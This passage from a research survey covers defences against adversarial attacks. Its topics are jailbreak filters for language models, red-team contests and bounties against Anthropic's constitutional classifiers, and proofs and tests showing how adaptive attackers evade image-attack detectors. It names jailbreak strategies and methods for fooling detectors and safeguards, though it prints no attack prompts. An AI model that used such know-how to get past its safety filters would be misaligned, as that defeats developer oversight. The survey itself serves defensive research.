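PatchCleanser still benefits from training, but the training uses masked images instead of attacks. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on images with masks in approximately the most damaging positions, which raised the certified share for a 3% patch from 58.1% to 62.3%. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), training on masked images raised the share of traffic-sign images that PatchCleanser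 certified from 1.7% to 53.5% with one classifier and from 4.8% to 60.0% with another. Because the defender chooses the masks, the classifier has to generalise to new images but not to new attacks.

Certified defences for object detectors look weaker than learned ones in ordinary tests. Zheng and colleagues attacked a YOLOv3 network with a single patch that reduced average precision to 32.2%. The certified defences ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard raised it to 69.2% and 68.5%, while the learned defences NutNet and NAPGuard both reached 87.4%. However, the attack did not target any of the defences, so the comparison shows how much precision a certified defence gives up for its guarantee when the attacker ignores the defence. It does not show how well the learned defences would withstand a patch designed to defeat them.

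## Experiments on language-model filters trained on generated variants

The defences in this section are learned filters for language models. An input filter checks the user's request, an output filter checks the model's answer, and either can block what looks harmful. They usually target jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to provide something its developer trained it to refuse. PatchCleanser can guarantee its answer because a patch has to fit inside a region of known size, but an attacker can change every word of a request to a language model, so no small set of masks is sure to cover the attack.

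Attackers can easily produce many variants of a jailbreak by rewording it. After observing a single attack, a defender can likewise use a language model to generate many similar ones and train a filter on them.

### A thousand examples from one attack

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this idea on six attack strategies: PAIR, ReNeLLM, Skeleton Key, many-shot jailbreaking, Crescendo and Cipher. They ran each strategy on 100 harmful requests to produce training attacks and on another 100 to produce test attacks, then ran an altered version of each strategy on a third 100. No request appeared in more than one set, so a filter could not pass the tests by memorising requests.

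The defender observed up to 25 successful attacks from each strategy. Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model, summarised how an observed attack worked and wrote a similar attack for a different harmful request. It made 1,000 such attempts per strategy. Five defences used the results, along with harmless requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

| Defence | Use of the observed and generated attacks | Change in protection on altered strategies |
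|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned filter | Continues training an existing input filter on attacks and an equal number of harmless requests | Smaller loss |
| Few-shot filter | Shows an existing filter the five most similar known attacks | Smaller loss |
| Text patterns | A language model writes patterns that match attacks but not harmless requests | Larger loss |
| Embedding classifier | Fits a simple classifier to numerical summaries of the prompts | Larger loss |
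| Defence prompt | Adds a reminder to each request before the model reads it | Sometimes a gain |

The tests covered GPT-4o and two smaller models, each behind the input filter Llama Guard 2. The fine-tuned filter did best. Given one observed attack per strategy, it reduced the average success rate of new attacks by 99.6% for the same strategies and by 93.6% for altered versions of them.

Llama-3.1-70B generated nearly all the training attacks, whereas the test attacks came from the original attack software. The filter therefore cannot have relied only on artefacts of Llama's output, though it may still have learned artefacts of the six strategies.

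Peng and colleagues set the fine-tuned filter's threshold so that the system refused harmless training requests at the same rate as before. All five defences increased refusals on WildChat. The researchers show the rates only in a graph and describe the increase for the fine-tuned filter as minimal. They also point out that Llama Guard 2 had probably not been trained on WildChat, so the increase may be small partly because fine-tuning adapted the filter to WildChat. Refusals could rise more on other harmless traffic.

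### Variety and volume

Peng and colleagues also varied the number of generation attempts from 0 to 1,000, keeping to one observed attack per strategy. The average attack success rate across both test sets fell from 12% to about 1.3% for the fine-tuned filter, and roughly halved for the text patterns and the embedding classifier. The defence prompt did better than the fine-tuned filter without generated examples, but hardly improved as more were added.

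A larger training set usually means longer training as well as more varied examples. To separate these effects, the researchers repeated each smaller set until it was as large as the full one. With no generated examples, the filter trained on many copies of the same observed attack. The repetition kept the number of training steps and the balance between attacks and harmless requests about the same, so the improvement must have come mostly from the variety of examples.

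However, each generated attack could also contain a different harmful request, whereas the copies of an observed attack all contained the same one. A filter trained on copies might learn to recognise the subject of that request instead of the strategy. The experiment did not compare 1,000 rewordings of one request with 1,000 requests in one wording, a comparison that would show which kind of variety matters. It also did not leave a whole strategy out of training, so it does not show whether more examples of six strategies help against a seventh.

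Test sets can have the same problem. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found that the prompts in one published set of attacks shared an underlying request and differed mainly in their endings. The paper's replacement set combines the same type of attack with 850 different requests.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, separated the effects of variety and volume more directly. They fixed the amount of training text at a quarter of the full set and increased the number of ways they transformed it, such as translation and paraphrasing. Detection generally improved, and in a separate test, increasing the amount of text also helped.

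In experiments by Peng and colleagues, the strength of the generating model mattered less than the number of examples. Moving from the weakest model (8 billion parameters) to the strongest (up to 405 billion) lowered attack success against the fine-tuned filter by about 40%, though not steadily. The other defences hardly benefited from stronger models. One possible reason is that the generating models differ in how readily they comply with requests to write attacks.

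In some of the generated examples, the model copied the style of an attack but lost the harmful request. A filter trained on these learns to block harmless text. Sharma and colleagues warn that poor examples can make a filter worse, and recommend checking that each generated attack gets a harmful answer from a model without safeguards. *Peer Pressure* (2026), which trains attack generators and filters against each other, builds a similar check into training by giving a generator no reward for an attack that drifts off the subject or draws a harmless answer. It also replaces 30% of the harmful requests with borderline harmless ones, to discourage the filters from blocking too much.

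### Filters trained from written rules

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, train filters without needing an observed attack. They write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, and a language model writes requests and answers for each subject. Software then transforms these examples, and another model writes new attacks based on descriptions of known techniques. They train the filters on all of this and on ordinary harmless text.

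The main automated test concerned chemical weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of held-out jailbreak attempts without filters and more than 95% with input and output filters. The researchers also set aside 5,681 attempts that used techniques and transformations not among those used to train the filters. These attempts come closer to testing the filters on unseen generators than the altered strategies in *Rapid Response* do. The 95% figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the filters' thresholds to maximise detection on their collection of attacks, subject to limits on false positives.

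On 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for harmless questions about chemistry. The filters also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

The output filter did better on attacks with unfamiliar transformations than on those with familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues explain that the transformations changed the requests, which the filter does not read. The unfamiliar attacks also tended to produce worse answers, which may have looked more suspicious. This result is therefore weaker evidence of generalisation than it first appears.

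A useful answer to a harmful request has to convey the harmful information, however the attacker words the request. This suggests a useful invariant that an output filter can test for. The attacker can still try to disguise the answer, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that this sometimes worked against the earlier filters, because the output filter could not see the request that explained the disguise. But disguise can also make the answers less useful. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another.

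### Unfamiliar families and later attacks

A stricter test leaves a whole family of attacks out of training and then tests the filter on that family. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) did this in turn for four families of attacks that try to extract a model's hidden instructions. Its detector caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the held-out family and flagged no harmless prompts.

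All four families had the same narrow goal, which may have made a new family easier to recognise. Each test contained only about 1,000 harmless prompts, so the actual false positive rate could still be about 0.3%.

Results on broader collections are less encouraging. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes research in which splitting the data randomly into training and test sets gave a detector an AUC several points higher than holding out a whole dataset did. Many of the features the detectors used were artefacts of how researchers had collected the prompts in particular datasets.

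Generated test prompts carry a similar risk because they may reflect researchers' assumptions about how attackers write. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) avoids them for this reason. It also tests detectors on harmless prompts that contain suspicious wording, since a filter that has learned only to look for such wording will block these prompts.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how quickly a filter goes out of date. They used 3,900 jailbreaks written by people, not generated variants, and 19,650 harmless requests, all dated from February to December 2023. A filter trained on the first month missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

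They then retrained the filter every week, using its own decisions as labels for the new requests. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, retraining lowered the share of missed attacks from 4% to 0.3%, and worked as well as having people label everything. The method depends on attacks changing slowly, because a filter that misses a completely new attack will add it to the training data labelled as harmless.

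The data may make this problem look smaller than it is. For part of the collection, Piet and colleagues simulated daily traffic by drawing jailbreaks from a public website in proportion to their popularity, so popular ones could appear many times. They also assumed that attackers did not respond to the filter. The simulated attackers are therefore close to the replaying attacker described earlier.

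Another method, intended for new attacks, resembles running a suspect file in isolation. It separates a possible jailbreak from its request, combines it with other requests known to be harmful, and checks whether a language model now answers them. At a false positive rate of 1%, this method missed 4.1% of attacks, while the retrained filter missed 0.2%. But it caught some unfamiliar attacks that the filter had missed.

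### Tests by people trying to defeat the filters

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. Most failed, although most had shown near-zero attack success in their original evaluations. This is strong evidence that scores on fixed attack sets can overstate robustness.

Sharma and colleagues tested an early version of their filters against people who knew how the system was built. They invited 405 participants, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on nearly all of ten forbidden questions. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had submitted a method that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

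That version was unusable because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's public website. An improved version with the same rules refused about 1.74%, and fewer of the participants' prompts succeeded against it in a sample. However, the participants had written those prompts against the early version, so the comparison does not show how the improved one would have done in the same contest.

Cunningham and colleagues also used people to test later designs. Their main change was a single filter that reads the request and the answer together. The final design first runs a check that takes little compute on the language model's internal activations, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger filter. All the larger filters were trained on generated data. In the table, an attack is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the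 detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Attempts | Serious attacks found | Per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Two filters in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Internal check, then a filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

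The refusal rates are low enough for everyday use, and some of the refused requests may have been harmful. The older design also has a low refusal rate, at 0.073%, so the new designs probably account for little of the improvement over the 0.38 points reported in 2025.

The tests found too few serious attacks to rank the systems reliably. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The systems also guarded different language models, and the payments and questions changed between tests.

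Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Nobody in the programme found one for the system with two filters in sequence either, if a universal jailbreak had to produce answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-filter system, with considerable effort and automated tools.

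## Perturbations that must stay near a given input: what can be proved

An attacker who rewords a prompt can replace every word, but a perturbation budget requires each adversarial image to stay close to a particular original. Whether this leaves too few variants to draw from, or forces them to resemble one another, depends on what the attacker may choose and whether the same choice has to work on many inputs.

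| What the attacker chooses | Are there many variants? | Do they succeed equally? | Do they share an invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A free pattern, such as a patch, a malware file or a prompt | Yes | Exactly for some malware, roughly for patches | Sometimes, when the harm requires one |
| A small pattern reused on many inputs (a universal perturbation) | Yes, generators keep producing new ones | Roughly, for one generator and network | Probably within one generator, less clearly across generators |
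| A small perturbation computed for one input | Yes for many inputs, but few or none for others | Each one either changes that input's label or does not | Yes, but testing for it causes many false positives |

The answers about free patterns and universal perturbations come mainly from experiments. Those about perturbations computed for one input come largely from geometry.

### Allowed patterns and successful ones

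If an attacker may change each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image by a whole number from −10 to 10, the number of allowed patterns is

$$21^{150{,}528}\approx10^{199{,}000},$$

or fewer if some values are already close to 0 or 255. Two random patterns have almost nothing in common, since their cosine (the normalised inner product) is typically only about 0.003.

Requiring perturbations to stay close to the original does not make the pool small, and an attacker could assemble an enormous collection without any near copies. If every value moves by +10 or −10 at random, the probability that two such patterns have a cosine beyond $\pm t$ is at most $2e^{-dt^2/2}$, where $d$ is the number of values. For $t=0.1$ this is less than $10^{-326}$, so there is a collection of $10^{163}$ patterns in which no two have a cosine above 0.1.

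However, an attacker needs allowed patterns that also change the label. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated how much longer a random perturbation has to be than the best one. For a linear classifier with two classes, the shortest perturbation that changes the label is perpendicular to the decision boundary. A random direction has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt d$ with that perpendicular, so the attacker has to go about $\sqrt d$ times as far, or 388 times for this image. If the attacker can choose the best perturbation in a random $m$-dimensional subspace, the factor is only about $\sqrt{d/m}$, which is 10 when $m$ is 1% of $d$. Fawzi and colleagues proved that both estimates hold with high probability, including for nonlinear classifiers if the decision boundary does not curve too sharply.

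Random noise at the full budget therefore works only on inputs where an optimised attack could succeed with roughly 1/388 of that strength. Nearly all of the $10^{199{,}000}$ patterns may fail on a typical image.

Even a tiny share of such a number can be huge. If the classifier's score is linear and the attacker needs only half the largest effect the budget allows, every pattern that moves each value by a whole number from 5 to 10 in the harmful direction succeeds. There are $6^{150{,}528}$, or about $10^{117{,}000}$, such patterns, but two of them typically have a cosine of 0.95. Successful variants are not necessarily hard to recognise just because there are many of them, so how much they can differ also matters.

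### Perpendicular attacks on one input

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, worked out how many successful perturbations of one input can be perpendicular to one another. Let $g$ be the gradient of the classifier's loss at the input, and let $\gamma$ be the rise in loss that changes the label. To a first approximation, a perturbation $r$ succeeds if $g\cdot r\ge\gamma$. Suppose that $k$ perpendicular perturbations, each no longer than $\varepsilon$, all succeed. Writing $\hat r_i$ for the $i$th perturbation scaled to unit length,

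$$\|g\|^2\;\ge\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}(g\cdot\hat r_i)^2\;\ge\;k\,\frac{\gamma^2}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad k\le\Big(\frac{\varepsilon\|g\|}{\gamma}\Big)^2 .$$

The attacker can reach this limit, rounded down and capped at $d$, by choosing $k$ mutually perpendicular directions that all make the same angle with $g$. If the best attack needs only a tenth of the budget, there are 100 mutually perpendicular attacks.

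On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 perpendicular attacks per image against one network, each within an $\ell_2$ budget of 5. The most vulnerable images had more than 200. About 25 of the 44 also fooled a second network. For a pair of convolutional networks, the averages were only 15 attacks against the first and 2 that also fooled the second.

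*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports a similar search on Inception v3, an image classifier, which found more than 50 perpendicular attacks for 30% of the images. After adversarial training, about 80% of images had no successful attack aligned with the gradient at the larger budgets, while most of the others had at least 90 such attacks. Some of the 80% may still be vulnerable, because this kind of training can make the gradient a poor guide to attacks without removing them.

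Attackers also do not need access to every dimension. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that confining an attack to a fixed subspace substantially reduced its success only when the subspace had less than about 10% of the input's dimensions. An attacker could therefore divide an image's values into ten blocks and often find a separate attack in each. These attacks would be perpendicular because no two would change the same value.

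Every attack in the calculation has an inner product of at least $\gamma$ with $g$. A defender cannot test for this directly, because it receives only the sum $x+r$ and $g$ changes from one image to the next. A universal perturbation gives a learned defence more regularity to learn from, because the same pattern, or patterns from a shared subspace, can appear in many images.

### From a detector to a classifier

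A detector might still recognise perturbed images without knowing the originals. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that a detector that could do this for every nearby attack could also be used to label attacked images correctly.

Treat the classifier and its detector as one function $f$, which returns either a label or a rejection. Call $f$ robust at distance $\varepsilon$ on an input $x$ with correct label $y$ if it meets two conditions:

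- It accepts $x$ and labels it $y$.
- For every input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, it either returns $y$ or rejects the input.

Without the condition on $x$ itself, a detector that rejected everything would count as perfect. Let $\beta$ be the share of inputs on which $f$ is not robust. Tramèr uses $f$ to build a classifier that never rejects. Given a possibly perturbed input $\hat x$, it does the following:

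1. Run $f$ on $\hat x$. If $f$ returns a label, output that label.
2. If $f$ rejects $\hat x$, search for any point $x'$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ that $f$ accepts, and output its label.
3. If there is no such point, guess.

Suppose that $f$ is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ on $x$, and that the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to reach $\hat x$. The search cannot come up empty, because $x$ itself lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and $f$ accepts it. The search may find another accepted point $x'$ instead, but the triangle inequality gives

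$$d(x,x')\;\le\;d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\;=\;\varepsilon .$$

Within that distance, $f$ either returns $y$ or rejects, so every point it accepts has the label $y$. The new classifier is therefore correct without having to identify the original input. Perturbations of size up to $\varepsilon/2$ can make it fail on at most a share $\beta$ of inputs.

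Suppose inputs are points on a line, with one original at 0 labelled A and another at 10 labelled B. A detector labels points up to 1 as A and points from 9 upwards as B, and rejects everything in between. It is robust at distance 8, because moving an original by up to 8 never produces the other label. Given the point 4, the classifier searches from 0 to 8, finds accepted points only between 0 and 1, and answers A. Given the point 5, which is more than 4 from either original, it searches from 1 to 9 and finds both labels. This is why the classifier's robust distance is half the detector's. Tramèr compares the argument to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

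Three kinds of error count towards $\beta$. A false positive on the original can leave the search with nothing to find. A missed attack can supply an accepted point with the wrong label. The underlying classifier may also mislabel the original. If FPR is the false positive rate, FNR the share of attacks missed and $R$ the ordinary error rate, then

$$\beta\;\le\;\text{FPR}+\text{FNR}+R .$$

One published detector for CIFAR-10 had rates of 20%, 19% and 5% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 4. These rates imply that a classifier exists that is at least 56% accurate under any attack of length 2. The best robust classifier known to Tramèr was 10% accurate at that distance.

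The search takes the most computation. With whole-number changes and $\varepsilon=10$, the region around one image contains $11^{150{,}528}$ points, or about $10^{157{,}000}$. An optimiser might find an accepted point without trying them all, but it isn't guaranteed to. But the construction needs no more training data than the detector did.

Tramèr also proves the converse. Given a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$, a defender can build a detector for distance $\varepsilon$ by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled point within $\varepsilon/2$. If the detector accepted a misclassified attack at distance $\varepsilon$, the point halfway between the attack and the original input would have the same wrong label, so the classifier would not be robust at $\varepsilon/2$. This detector also needs a search that takes a lot of computation, and it rejects or mislabels every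 clean input on which the classifier is not robust.

### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check the published results of 14 detectors. He compared the classifier accuracy that each result implied at $\varepsilon/2$ with that of the best robust classifiers he knew of. Twelve of the 14 results implied a better classifier than any of these. The table shows some of the results, including both exceptions.

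| Data and budget $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy implied by the detector | Best classifier at $\varepsilon/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\ell_2$, 8.9 | at least 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 20 of 255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8 of 255 (exception) | at least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 10 of 255 | at least 76% | 30% |
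| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 26 of 255 | at least 7% | 5% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 2 of 255 (exception) | at least 30% | 55% |

The MNIST claim cannot be right for every attack. Its perturbation budget is much larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace one real digit with another. Other gaps are small, such as the two-point gap in the ImageNet result at 26/255, though the sum of the three error rates may understate what a detector achieved.

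A large gap is strong evidence against a claim but doesn't disprove it, because the implied classifier is very slow, and slow classifiers may be far more robust than fast ones. Tramèr doubts this, since a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does. For example, a classifier adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 can resist attacks on all of its training images and still fail on new ones.

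Results for detectors and classifiers with proven guarantees closely match the theorem. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 4/255, and a separately developed detector had 37% at 8/255.

Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and Tramèr interpreted their results as claims about the worst case. If a detector caught 95% of one generator's output, that result would look implausible under this interpretation, even though it could be correct as measured.

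### Finite pools and other cases outside the theorem

The theorem restricts detectors meant to stop every attack within some distance. It does not rule out a detector that recognises a finite pool or the output of one generator. The proof fails for such a detector because the search covers every point near $\hat x$, and most of these points are not in the pool. The detector may accept a misclassified point without missing any attack it was built to catch. The high accuracy of Akhtar and colleagues' detector on unseen variants from its training generator is therefore compatible with the theorem.

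The same idea gives a practical defence when the pool of patterns is small and known. Suppose the attacker adds one of 250 known patterns to an image. The defender can subtract each pattern in turn, and one of the 250 results will be the original, unless some values were cut off at 0 or 255. Every accepted result has the right label if the detector accepts the original and never accepts a wrongly labelled image that has one pattern added and another subtracted. This takes 250 trials instead of $10^{157{,}000}$, but it fails if the attacker uses a pattern from outside the pool.

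The theorem holds for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. One such distance is the number of bytes inserted, deleted or replaced in a file, so the theorem also applies to malware detectors claimed to catch every change up to a fixed number of edits. Tramèr notes, however, that patch size does not satisfy the inequality. For example, two small patches in opposite corners fit inside a single patch only if it covers most of the image.

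A defender can also gain from rejection by seeing the unlabelled test inputs before choosing a model. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, combine this with Tramèr's converse. They look for a model $h$ that gives the correct label everywhere within $\varepsilon/3$ of the point one third of the way from each original to its perturbed version. They reject any input that has a differently labelled point within $\varepsilon/3$. If the model accepts a perturbed input, the point two thirds of the way along must have the same label, because it is within $\varepsilon/3$ of that input. The two-thirds point is also within $\varepsilon/3$ of the one-third point, so the label is correct.

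Waiting without rejecting requires that some classifier can resist attacks at distance $2\varepsilon$. The combined method requires this only at $2\varepsilon/3$, so for the same data it can tolerate attacks three times as large. But because the defender does not know where the one-third points are, the method has to look for a model that is stable over a larger region, and may not find one.

### Small margins as an invariant

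Successful nearby attacks do share a property that a defender can test for without the original. They cannot be far across the decision boundary. Let the margin $q(u)$ be the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores at an input $u$. Suppose that moving an input by a distance $s$ changes the gap between any two scores by at most $Ks$. If an attack moves $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$ to $\hat x$ and changes the label, the old label was ahead of the new one by at least $q(x)$ and is now behind it by at least $q(\hat x)$. Therefore

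$$q(x)+q(\hat x)\;\le\;K\varepsilon .$$

At least one of the two margins is at most $K\varepsilon/2$. A detector that rejects every input with a margin that small therefore catches every successful attack on any original it accepts, whatever generator produced the attack. The factor of two from Tramèr's theorem also appears here, because no perturbation of size $\varepsilon/2$ or less can change the label of an original with a margin above $K\varepsilon/2$.

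Many harmless inputs also have small margins, and for ordinary networks the provable values of $K$ are so large that the detector would reject almost everything. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, therefore estimate $K$ separately for each input. On one CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every successful attack tested, but only 62–82% of these attacks met the conditions for a formal guarantee. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, one detector also flagged 93.6% of clean images. Adversarial training of the classifier, which enlarges the margins, reduced this to 32.2%.

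*KoALA* (2025) proves that a different test works, one that checks whether two ways of matching an input to a class disagree. The proof also requires large enough margins between classes.

### Attacks that a bounded defender cannot recognise

A detector that could run Tramèr's search, or calculate $K$ exactly, would need far more computing power than real defenders have. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study what an attacker can achieve against defenders with limited computing power. They define a transferable attack as a procedure for producing inputs with two properties:

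- Every defender below a given size gives wrong answers to a large share of the inputs.
- No such defender flags them at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs.

Size here is the number of logic gates in the defender's circuit, which measures how much it can compute.

One example uses public-key encryption, which lets anyone encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key read it. Each natural input consists of a public key, a visible bit and an encrypted copy of that bit. The correct label is the encrypted bit, so a classifier can learn to copy the visible one. The attacker encrypts a random bit and replaces the visible bit with an independent random one. A defender who cannot break the encryption has no information about the label and is wrong about half the time. The defender also cannot flag the mismatched inputs, because detecting a mismatch requires decrypting the bit.

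This kind of encryption is randomised, so the attacker can draw as many variants as needed. Every variant that fools the copying classifier has a visible bit that differs from the encrypted one. This mismatch causes the error, but a bounded defender cannot test for it and so cannot use it as an invariant.

Gluch and colleagues let the attacker submit any input, and point out that Tramèr's reduction does not apply in their setting. But in this example, limiting how far the attacker can move an input would not help the defender. The attacker can take a natural input and flip its visible bit if a coin lands heads. This produces exactly the same distribution of attacks, changes at most one bit and leaves the correct label unchanged.

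The example is artificial. Gluch and colleagues can attach an encrypted bit to the inputs of any classification task so that natural inputs keep their labels and a transferable attack becomes possible. This does not show that the original task has such an attack.

They also prove a general result for classification tasks that a sufficiently small circuit can learn. For any size $S$, at least one of these exists:

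- an attack of size about $S$ that works against every defender smaller than about $\sqrt S$
- a defence of size about $S$ that withstands every attacker smaller than about $\sqrt S$.

The proof treats attack and defence as a game in which the defender scores points for labelling inputs correctly and for telling attacks from natural inputs. When both sides can randomise, each has a nearly optimal strategy that picks at random from a limited number of circuits. If the game favours the attacker, the attacker's random mixture of circuits is the transferable attack.

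The theorem's guarantees are weak. With one choice of constants, it guarantees that either an attack or a defence exists. The attack makes every small defender wrong at least 21% of the time, while flag rates for attacks and natural inputs differ by less than two percentage points. The defence either keeps its error rate below 54% or flags attacks and natural inputs at rates that differ by at least 0.1 percentage points. The theorem does not establish which of the two exists for a practical task such as labelling photographs.

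The result does not extend to every task with several valid answers. Under cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues construct such a task, in which an attacker can defeat any fixed model of limited size, but no single attack defeats every defender who does further computation after seeing the input. Whether a defender withstands an attack can therefore depend on when the defender computes as well as how much.

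*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves a related limit for filters that read prompts. Under a cryptographic assumption, for any language model there is a somewhat slower second model and a generator that disguises harmful requests as adversarial prompts for it. The second model answers the disguised requests almost as the first would answer the originals, and no filter that runs much faster than the second model can reliably tell these prompts from harmless ones. The theorem concerns a specially constructed model, so it does not show that existing models have such prompts. It also does not cover filters that read the model's answer or its internal activations.

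## Perturbations that must stay near a given input: what tests have found

The proofs allow for a detector that works well against one generator but fails against an attacker who knows about the detector. Most tests of real detectors have found this. In the best-known study, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors that seven papers had proposed over about a year.

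### Ten detectors and three levels of knowledge

Carlini and Wagner considered three attackers. The first attacks the classifier and does not know a detector exists. The second knows the type of detector and how its developers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. The third has everything, including the detector's parameters.

| Attacker's knowledge | Result |
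|---|---|
| None | Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had reported |
| Partial | The attacks evaded all five detectors tested at this level |
| Full | All ten failed: five added no robustness, three added a little, and two added a useful amount only on simple images |

Attackers with full knowledge look for an image $x'$ near the original $x$ that satisfies both the classifier and the detector. In general form, they minimise

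$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\,\big(\ell_C(x')+\ell_D(x')\big),$$

where $\ell_C$ falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong label, $\ell_D$ falls as the detector becomes less suspicious, and $c$ sets how much these matter compared with distance. There is no fixed perturbation budget, so a detector's benefit appears as an increase in the average length of the successful perturbations.

| What the detector examines | Unaware attacker | Average length, without → with the detector |
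|---|---|---|
| The image, using an extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | 98.5% caught (MNIST) | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| The image, using a separate network | 98% caught (MNIST) | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| The classifier's activations, using a separate network | 81% caught, 28% false positives (CIFAR-10) | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Similarity to training images in the last hidden layer | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | 2.05 → 3.81 (MNIST) |
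| Disagreement between randomised copies of the classifier | 75% caught (MNIST), 95% (CIFAR-10) | 2.05 → 3.68 (MNIST), about five times longer on CIFAR-10 |

The third row is the detector of Metzen and colleagues from the first section. It caught 99% of attacks made with simpler methods.

Some detectors failed against unaware attackers even when they were trained and tested on the same attack. Carlini and Wagner trained the first two detectors in the table on examples from their own attack, but on CIFAR-10 these detectors caught 70% of attacks only at a false positive rate of 40%. Another detector, which examined statistics of the hidden layers, had caught 80% of an older attack's examples with no false positives. When its first stage was retrained on Carlini and Wagner's attack, it caught 56% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and flagged 40% of clean images. The stronger attack evidently left less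 for these detectors to learn, even with plenty of examples.

One apparent invariant of adversarial examples was an artifact of the MNIST dataset. A detector used principal component analysis, which describes images by the directions in which they vary most. It relied on perturbed digits having unusual values along the directions in which clean digits hardly vary. MNIST digits sit in the centre of a black frame, so these directions consist mostly of border pixels that are almost always zero, and the attacks happened to change those pixels. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such frame. On MNIST, attacks that made no change along those low-variance directions evaded the detector.

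The randomised detector resisted attack best. It classifies each image 30 times using dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons, and flags images whose predictions vary. The detector looked fairly robust against Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, still catching 60% of the examples. They then rewrote the attack's objective so that each image had to fool many randomised copies of the network at once, and 98% of the attacks succeeded.

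### Detectors that examine many inputs at once

A single perturbed image may look ordinary even if a large collection of them does not. Some detectors therefore compare a whole set of inputs with a set of natural images. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD),

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(a,a')+\mathbb{E}\,k(b,b')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b),$$

where $a,a'$ are random members of one set, $b,b'$ are random members of the other, and $k$ measures how similar two inputs are. It is zero if the two distributions are the same.

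Carlini and Wagner found that an MMD test could not detect their attacks on CIFAR-10 even with 10,000 examples. *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, 2022) shows that the choice of $k$ matters. SAMMD, a newer test that compares the classifier's internal activations, detected three standard attacks every time with only 30 to 50 examples.

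They then built an attack that perturbs 250 images together to lower the MMD between their activations and those of natural images. Targeting one late layer reduced SAMMD's detection rate to 1% with 100 examples, but tests at many earlier layers still detected 80–100% of the sets. When the attack targeted every layer, detection with 100 examples fell to 0–3% at each layer, and 97% of the images still fooled the classifier.

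Hiding better cost the attacker some success, as these results against SAMMD show:

| Weight on looking natural | Images that fool the classifier | Sets of 300 detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 32 | 97% | 6% |
| 128 | 58% | 0.3% |

The test had a nominal false positive rate of 5%, so a detection rate of 6% is barely better than flagging sets at random. Detectors needed more than 1,000 adversarial examples to perform acceptably against this attack.

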